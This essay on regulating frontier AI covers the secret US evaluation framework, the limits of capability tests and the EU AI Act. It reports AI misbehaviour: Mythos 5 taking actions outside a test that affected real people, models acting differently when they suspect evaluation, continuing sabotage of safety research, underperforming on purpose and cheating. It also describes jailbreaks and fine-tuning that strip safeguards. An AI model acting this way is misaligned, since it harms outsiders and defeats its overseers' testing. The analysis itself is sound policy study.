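OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company said the limited release was a short-term step and the best route to general availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

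The process was supposed to be ready by 1 August. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official told Axios it was ready and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described the reported definition of a covered model. The model must be closed-source, meaning that the developer keeps the parameters to itself, and it must have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with a briefing on the framework said that nobody had clearly defined the last two requirements.

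| | Executive order, 2 June | Commerce letter, 12 June | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines coverage | Result of a classified test of hacking ability | The names of two models | Closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk |
| Who decides | Director of the NSA | Commerce Secretary | A group of officials runs the review |
| Consequence | Voluntary access for the government, up to 30 days | Licence needed for any foreign user | Voluntary access for the government, up to 30 days |
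| Published criteria | None | None | None |

The White House has kept its AI evaluation framework secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. More than two dozen groups from the left and the right also asked the White House to release it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The first batch of records ran to 132 pages, but nearly everything of interest was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

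On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November. The government's index of the withheld records lists 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials have therefore been using the "covered model" category for months, though outsiders cannot read its definition.

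### How much has to be secret?

The government says it is withholding the framework because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for the test itself. A developer that knew the exact hacking problems could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA.

It is a much weaker reason for hiding what the category means. At the start of training, a developer that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether its model will be covered, so it loses the main advantage of compute triggers. Outsiders also cannot notice a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend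 on AI companies for money, should check the assessments, and that the government's standards institute should publish criteria for trusted partners.

Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This seems the better approach. For example, an official could announce that the NSA reviews models able to take over a defended corporate network without human help. A start-up with a customer-service chatbot would then know not to expect a review, and the announcement would not reveal any test questions.

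### One hazard at a time

Under the executive order, hacking is the only capability that can make a model a covered frontier model. A model that could guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at attacking computers would not be covered. The reported August definition refers to national security risk in general, which may be wider, but how much wider is unclear without a definition of that risk.

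There are good reasons to start with a single hazard, such as hacking. The NSA already employs people who can judge exploits, and an exploit either works or does not, whereas biological advice is much harder to test safely. Officials would also have only one threshold to debate. However, a test for one kind of harm does not detect others, which is why the UN's system for chemicals has ten classes of health hazard. A narrow trigger does little harm unless people come to assume that a model that passes the hacking review is safe in general.

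The framework's exclusion of open models is harder to defend on grounds of hazard. Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and keep using it whatever the developer or the government later decides, so the same ability is probably more dangerous in an open model than in a closed one. The administration's reason seems to be practical. Many leading open models are Chinese, and a framework built on voluntary cooperation was "never going to be the right tool" for them, as the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That reason applies to Chinese developers, but an American company that releases open models could cooperate as easily as Anthropic.

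### Similar models, different rules

The main appeal of rules triggered by capability is that they should treat equally capable models alike. The Commerce letter did not do this if Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House raised questions that a capability threshold is meant to answer. In a letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer, whether public models also had it, and whether the department had assessed every model against the same standard.

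The government could reply that equal capability does not mean equal risk. If Fable's safeguards had failed and another model's had held, users could access the dangerous capability only through Fable. That distinction is valid, but it would base the trigger on risk rather than capability, and officials would have to test every developer's safeguards as well as its models. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a jailbreak.

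The history between the government and Anthropic made the unequal treatment look worse. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, and Sacks attributes a different motive to them. But when the criteria are secret, neither the company nor the government can convincingly show whether the company was singled out.

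### Eighteen days

The government acted much faster than the EU, which takes about five years to restrict one PFAS chemical. The letter took effect immediately, with no public comment period, and Anthropic removed the models within hours. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The controls ended after 18 days.

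Speed is valuable because a new model can reach hundreds of millions of people soon after its release. Officials could act quickly because export law gives them wide discretion. Capability testing did not contribute, since the agencies still had seven weeks to finish their benchmark. The same discretion let officials act on evidence that Anthropic says it received only by word of mouth. Every customer lost access, including those using the models to fix the kind of flaw that worried the government.

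Testing before release would avoid much of this. If officials examine a model during the 30 days the executive order allows, they can object before hospitals and software firms rely on it. Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Early testing did not prevent the dispute, possibly because no one had agreed beforehand which result would count as a failure.

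### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics argue that the voluntary framework is in practice a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration forced two models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI held back its own model at the government's request and waited for approval to release it widely. The think tank argues that every developer now understands what may happen if it refuses. It imagines an administration giving early access to one party's national committee before an election and denying it to the other's.

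The administration can cite the text of the order, the 30-day limit and the lack of any known penalty for declining. OpenAI agreed to the request and said this was the best path to a broad release. The claim that it acted out of fear is an inference from the timing. The party committee example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that anything like it has happened.

Still, the inference is reasonable, since a company that has just seen a competitor lose its two best products because of a letter will not treat the next request as optional. Developers seem to face several burdens of a licensing system, including delay and the need for official approval, without the protections a licensing statute would normally provide, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal. Axios reported that OpenAI regarded the government's reviews as unsustainable.

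Hardly anyone on either side of the dispute objects to a capability trigger in principle; the objection is to one that a few officials can apply without explaining it. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, provided that the law guarded against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

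### The incentive not to test

Even if every criterion were public, a capability trigger that takes effect when someone discovers that a model is dangerous would give the developer a reason not to find out. Compute triggers mostly avoid this problem because a company can hardly train a model without knowing roughly how many chips it used.

A hypothetical example shows how large the incentive not to test can be. Suppose a test costs $1 million, the developer thinks its model has a 20 percent chance of being over the threshold, and the duties above the threshold would cost $50 million. If the developer tests, its expected cost is $1 million + 0.2 × $50 million, or $11 million. If it doesn't test, it pays nothing. A developer could also test weakly, by using easy questions or stopping early, and get a reassuring result for its files.

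The events of 2026 may have strengthened this incentive. Anthropic drew attention to Mythos's hacking ability, and two months later it became the first developer to lose access to its own market. Other companies may conclude that they should say less. But developers also have reasons to look for dangerous abilities. They can sell a model that is good at finding software flaws to people who want to fix them, and a disaster caused by an untested model would be extremely expensive.

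The usual reply is that the law can require testing. Chemical law already does this. A company that makes enough of a substance to need toxicity tests under REACH cannot avoid a warning label by declining to run them. The EU likewise requires providers to evaluate models above its compute threshold, even if nobody suspects a danger. In the United States, under the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), licensed independent bodies would assess how very large frontier developers monitor and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer would find it harder to fool such an assessor than to fool itself, though much would depend on who chose and paid the assessor.

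Lawmakers could also reverse the default, so that a model counts as dangerous until a test shows otherwise. In the invented example, a developer that refused to test would then pay the full $50 million, far more than the $11 million expected cost of testing. Only a developer almost certain that its model was over the threshold would skip the test, and the rules would cover its model anyway. Anthropic has applied a version of this rule to itself. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it had not confirmed that the model had reached the threshold for weapons but could not rule it out.

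Neither remedy works without some other trigger. Lawmakers can't reasonably require every student who trains a small model to commission a biological weapons assessment, or presume that every spam filter is dangerous until its maker proves otherwise. They have to decide who must test without knowing what the tests will find. In practice that means setting a threshold for a proxy such as compute or spending, and a small model distilled from a dangerous one may fall below it. Its developer would have no duty to look for the danger, and officials might not learn of it until someone is harmed.

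## Whether an AI system's hazard can be measured

Lawmakers can classify chemicals by toxicity because toxicity is convenient to test. It is a property of the substance, so chlorine is as poisonous in a waterworks as in a warehouse. Laboratories that follow a standard method get similar results, and they can run the test before the substance goes on sale. The results also stay valid, because chlorine doesn't become more poisonous after it is tested. A regulator who wanted to classify AI models by hazard would need tests that nearly meet these four conditions.

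Chemical hazard tests are also imprecise. *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus et al., 2022) compared repeated studies of the same chemicals and found that two studies put a chemical in the same hazard category only about 60 percent of the time. It estimated the uncertainty in a lethal dose at a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. A substance with a true lethal dose of 250 milligrams per kilogram could therefore test anywhere from about 145 to 435, on either side of the cut-off between hazard categories at 300. Regulators have used these tests for decades despite this variability, so an AI test would not have to be very precise to be useful.

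### Building a capability evaluation

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. It begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm and how. For example, an intruder might get into a company's network and work through it until they control every machine. Evaluators then design tasks that stand in for the harm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

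The next stage is *elicitation*, which means bringing out a model's full ability. Evaluators give the model suitable tools, improve its instructions and let it work for a long time, then score it. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Finally, someone has to decide which score counts as dangerous.

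The network had no defenders trying to stop the intruder, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over a bank. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

A failed test is even harder to interpret. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. An evaluator might conclude that the model cannot do the task, but an attacker could keep trying until it succeeds.

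### One model, several scores

The amount of computing a model does during the test can change its score a great deal. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tested seven models on the same 32-step network with different token budgets. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. Raising the budget to 100 million improved scores by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. An improvement of that size would raise Opus 4.6's average to about 15.6 steps, close to the 16 that the institute later reported. If a law set its threshold at 12 steps, the same model would be below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

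A model's performance also depends on its tools. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of real software bugs to fix. The same model fixed 1.3 percent of them when it received the relevant files and had to answer at once, and 12.5 percent when it could search the code, edit it and run tests.

Safeguards can hide an ability without removing it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 on extra training for Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model that normally refused harmful requests, and cut its refusal rate to about 1 percent on two tests. Users of closed models cannot retrain them so freely, but they can look for jailbreaks. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests rose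 from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

A capability score therefore describes a model together with its tools, computing budget and safeguards. Evaluators could fix all of these in a standard protocol, much as toxicologists fix the species of animal and how they give the dose. This would make comparisons fair, but it would understate what a determined attacker could do with better tools. Alternatively, each evaluator could try to get the best possible performance from the model. That comes closer to measuring hazard, but the result then depends on the evaluator's skill and money, whereas the lethal dose of table salt does not depend on how skilled the toxicologist is.

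### Time horizons

The best-known attempt at a general unit of AI ability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the *50 percent time horizon*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve relating each model's success to the time the task took a person. A simple form of the curve is:

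chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If k is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person about 7 hours, a quarter of that horizon.

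In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

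At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so it is hard to keep a test difficult enough. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people 8 hours or less. When almost every task is easy for a model, the results give little information for fitting the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom. The corresponding ratio for a lethal dose is about 3, although the two calculations are not strictly comparable.

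Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but someone has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than $1 million. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, an equally demanding set the following year would need 32,000 hours.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps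 the way a thermometer does, so a test can show that one model is better than another without showing by how much.

This matters less for law than for forecasting, because a legal threshold only has to separate the models above it from those below. But it matters more when the threshold is defined as an amount of improvement, such as "significant help" compared with the tools people already have.

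### Work that is hard to score

A computer can check whether a program runs, but many dangerous projects also depend on judgment, such as deciding which of several failing approaches to abandon. METR's November report included tasks that require such judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models were still improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

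Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam converted the benchmark horizons from scores on a different index, which may account for part of the gap.

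The tests do not necessarily exaggerate hazard by the same factor. An employee wants work that is right nearly every time, but a criminal may need to succeed only once and may not care about code quality. The gap is more reassuring for long projects that are hard to check, where a single bad decision can waste months.

### Novices in the laboratory

Biology is one of those fields. Models' knowledge of chemistry and biology is already well beyond PhD level, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, but knowing an answer is different from getting an experiment to work. The most direct way to measure how much a model helps is an *uplift trial*, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how well they do.

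The research organisation Active Site ran the largest published trial in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, it assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They attempted harmless tasks chosen to resemble the skills that worry biosecurity experts.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
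|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only about four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the series, so the trial had little chance of detecting a difference on that measure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62, which would worry most biosecurity experts.

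Written tests had suggested a larger effect. In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic described a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts gave the plans an average score of 25 percent when people had only the internet and 63 percent when they also had Claude Opus 4. The two trials used different tasks and people, so their results do not contradict each other. But a regulator who saw only the planning trial might well have overestimated how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

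By the time Active Site published its results in February 2026, newer models had replaced the ones it tested. The same will happen with any trial that takes months to run. Active Site's results are weak evidence about the models on sale in December 2026. They may also be a poor guide to how models help trained biologists, who make fewer of the practical mistakes that stop a novice.

### Before release and after it

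Testers don't always test a model before its public release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that, because METR has limited capacity, its measurements may appear some time after a release, and that it may skip some releases altogether. Governments could require developers to delay release until testing is done. It is harder to prevent the test itself from exposing people to the hazard.

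In July 2026 UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. It had left internet access on because a real attacker would have it. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute said that no harm resulted, but it paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Those changes make tests safer but less like a real attack, a trade-off that toxicologists can avoid when they test a poison on rats.

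A test result can also go out of date. A released model's parameters may stay the same while other people build better tools for it, find a new jailbreak or, if the model is open, train it further. The hazard can also fall, for instance when companies repair the software flaws that a model is good at finding. An operator can calculate how much of today's tritium inventory will be left in ten years, but nobody can calculate how a model's abilities will change. An AI classification would therefore need an expiry date or a duty to test again.

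### What a model tends to do

Hacking skill and biological knowledge are capabilities. A *propensity* is what a model tends to do when it could do several things, such as whether it reports a mistake in its own work or conceals it. A more capable model doesn't necessarily have more dangerous propensities. It might never attack anyone without being told to, while a weaker model might do so often. Capability matters most when criminals misuse a model, because the criminal supplies the intention. Propensity matters as much as capability for *loss of control*, in which an AI system causes harm by acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

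Test results for an AI model may not carry over to other settings, because the model's behaviour can depend on the wording of a request, the job it has been given and whether the situation looks like a test. Some chemicals explode when dropped, and a tritium atom has a fixed chance of decaying in any given year. But tritium decays at the same rate in a laboratory as in a power plant, so the laboratory result applies in both places.

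The hacking incident shows how hard it is to measure propensity. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. An evaluator relying on the model's answers to questions about ethics would have predicted its behaviour badly.

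### Tests that a model can recognise

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in such an evaluation.

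A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test could be more hazardous in use than its evaluations indicate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it detects no such signs, and never when it does. If it detects them in 96 percent of test cases, evaluators will record misbehaviour in only 0.4 percent. If it detects them in 5 percent of real cases, its misbehaviour rate in use will be 9.5 percent, about 24 times the measured rate.

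The 96 percent figure does not show that this is happening. A model that considered whether it was being tested in every conversation would score 100 percent even if it could not tell tests from real use. The important questions are whether a model can tell them apart and whether it then acts differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models could distinguish tests from real use when asked to. On the second question, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal workings. In 43 percent of test transcripts, awareness of a test seemed to influence a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

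A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make its behaviour better or worse. A model might behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, and the test would then understate the hazard. Mythos 5 may have attacked partly because it believed its targets were simulated, in which case that belief made its behaviour in the test worse. Evaluators therefore cannot correct the measured rate by adding a safety margin in one direction.

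Evaluators can make tests more realistic. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, which greatly reduced how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. In later work with that kind of setting, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But when a task began with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did. UK AISI said it could not rule out that the models were behaving differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

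A model that detects that it is being tested can also spoil capability tests by deliberately doing badly. METR looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5 by having another AI read the model's written reasoning. METR judged deliberate underperformance unlikely and caught many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). This check works only while a model's reasoning is readable and reflects what it does. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

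### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the dangers its models posed as of July, claiming that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

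The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. The company had conceded some of the same weaknesses. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believed, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it appeared.

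If limited capability is the main reason for thinking the models safe, that conclusion holds only while someone can show that their capability is still limited. METR's own November results suggest that this is getting harder to show.

A second set of reviews concerned *automated research*, the use of AI to speed up AI development. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted the evidence as showing that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from the July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had by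 then crossed its early warning threshold.

Determining whether AI has made research "twice as fast" requires an estimate of how quickly the research would have gone without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement for themselves.

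### Are the tests good enough for coarse tiers?

A law could avoid many of these problems by using only two or three broad tiers, since the differences between models are often large enough to sort them that way. A model that takes over a simulated corporate network belongs in a different tier from one that cannot get past the first few steps, whichever token budget the evaluators choose. Even Lewis accepts that benchmark scores mostly put models in the right order. Chemical categories are also coarse, and they have been useful even though repeated studies often disagree.

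Success on a test is also much better evidence about a model's abilities than failure. If a model completes a dangerous task in a fair test, it has the ability, however wide the confidence intervals. Failure is still informative when the task is easy, since a model that cannot write a working program will not automate a cyberattack. Easy tasks are therefore enough to clear most small models with little effort.

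The case against relies mainly on models between these extremes. To show that a model is safe, evaluators must find tasks that are easier than causing the real harm but still too hard for the model, and few such tasks remain for the best models. A model may also fail a hard task only because the evaluators gave it too small a budget or poor tools. Developers who expect heavy regulatory duties will also dispute every choice in the test protocol, as they already dispute how to count compute.

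On present evidence, regulators could justify using capability tests to move a model into a stricter tier, but it would be much harder to justify releasing one of the most capable models from scrutiny because it passed. Toxicity tests, by contrast, can show that a chemical is not acutely toxic as readily as they can show that it is.

How far this holds depends on the hazard.

| Hazard | What evaluators can observe | Main weakness |
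|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Whether a model breaks into a simulated network | Few simulations include active defenders |
| Biological weapons | Whether people with a model do better at harmless laboratory tasks | Trials take months and few novices finish |
| Loss of control | How a model behaves in simulated workplaces | The model may recognise the test |

Hacking comes closest to having a usable test, because evaluators can repeat the test cheaply and the simulated target can closely resemble a real one. But anyone who builds such a test, including the agencies behind the classified American benchmark, still has to choose a budget, a set of tools and a passing score.

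For biological weapons, quick tests of an AI system's knowledge are repeatable but measure only part of what an attacker would need. Laboratory trials measure the danger more directly but are too slow to run for every release. A regulator could use the quick tests to assign a provisional tier and run occasional laboratory trials to check whether the scores still predict practical help. Setting the threshold would still require judgment, because nobody can ethically test whether a system helps someone build an actual weapon.

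Loss of control is the hazard furthest from having a usable test. Evaluators can measure some of the abilities it would require, such as working for days without supervision, and a model that lacked them would pose little danger of this kind. If a model has them, its classification depends on how it tends to behave, and a good result may reflect how it behaves when it detects signs of a test. A regulator would also have to consider the model's circumstances, including what access its developer gives it, who monitors it and how quickly someone could shut it down.

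## AI rules that apply by use

A *use-based rule* applies to an AI system when people use it for a particular purpose, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. Regulators can apply one without measuring everything a model can do, so they avoid many of the problems with capability tests. They need to know who is using the system, on whom and for which decisions. The EU's AI Act regulates many uses this way, and several American states have tried to do the same. Medical-device law has worked this way for decades.

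### Banned uses and high-risk uses

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest tier contains banned practices, eight of which have been banned since February 2025. One ban covers building face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and another covers inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

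Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images. A company breaks it by selling a system that is meant to make them, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly do so and lacks reasonable safeguards. The rule for sellers therefore depends on a system's capabilities and safeguards as well as its declared use, so a company that advertises its image generator for birthday cards still has to stop it from undressing people in photographs.

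The next tier contains high-risk uses, which are legal but carry heavy duties. A system can enter this tier in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product such as a lift, or be such a product itself, if EU product law requires an outside body to check that product. Or its use may appear in Annex III, a list covering eight areas:

- biometrics, such as face recognition
- critical infrastructure
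- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Each area covers only specific uses. The education area, for example, includes AI that grades exams but not AI that plans a school's lunch menu.

A system's classification depends on its *intended purpose*, which is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities.

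### A hiring tool under the AI Act

Suppose a software company sells a program that reads written job applications, scores each applicant and sends the 20 highest scorers to a supermarket chain's recruiters. The company trained it on records of past hiring, so it is an AI system. Its use is high-risk because Annex III of the EU AI Act lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The program would be illegal if it judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, because the European Commission reads the ban on emotion recognition at work as protecting applicants too.

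According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. That seems right, even when a recruiter makes the final hiring decision. If a program narrows 500 applicants to 20 before the recruiter chooses, it has already rejected 480.

The Act exempts minor tasks within the eight areas if they pose no significant risk. A system may qualify if it does one of the following:

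- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human judgment
- does preparatory work for an assessment

A program that only found duplicate applications or put CVs into a standard format could use this exemption. The scoring program cannot, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and predicting how well someone will do a job counts as profiling. A provider that uses the exemption must still document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments shortened the form.

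The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work.

| Software company (provider) | Supermarket chain (deployer) |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the program's life | Follow the instructions for use |
| Check the training data for bias | Make sure the data it enters are relevant |
| Write technical documents and instructions | Tell workers' representatives and applicants about the program |
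| Design the program so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| Assess compliance and register the program | Keep the program's logs for at least six months |
| Monitor the program after sale | Report risks and serious incidents |

The duties are split mostly according to what each company knows. Only the software company can examine the training data, and only the supermarket chain knows whether its recruiters ever question a score. No outside body has to check the program before it goes on sale, because only some biometric systems on the Annex III list can need such a check.

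#### When an employer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer may take on the provider's duties if it sells the program under its own name, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The last case matters most for general-purpose systems. A café owner who asks an ordinary chatbot to rank 30 applicants may have turned it into a hiring tool.

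The Commission tries to stop chatbot companies from passing all their responsibility to customers such as the café owner. If a company presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, because many companies explicitly market general-purpose systems for recruitment.

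A company that clearly and consistently excludes hiring as a use of its system can shift much of the responsibility to those who use it that way. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to give a new provider documents, technical access and a list of known faults, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The café owner could then have all the duties of a provider without the information needed to perform them. The owner would probably have to stop ranking applicants this way, which may be what the lawmakers wanted.

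### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the 2026 amendments postponed them.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| The two bans on sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |
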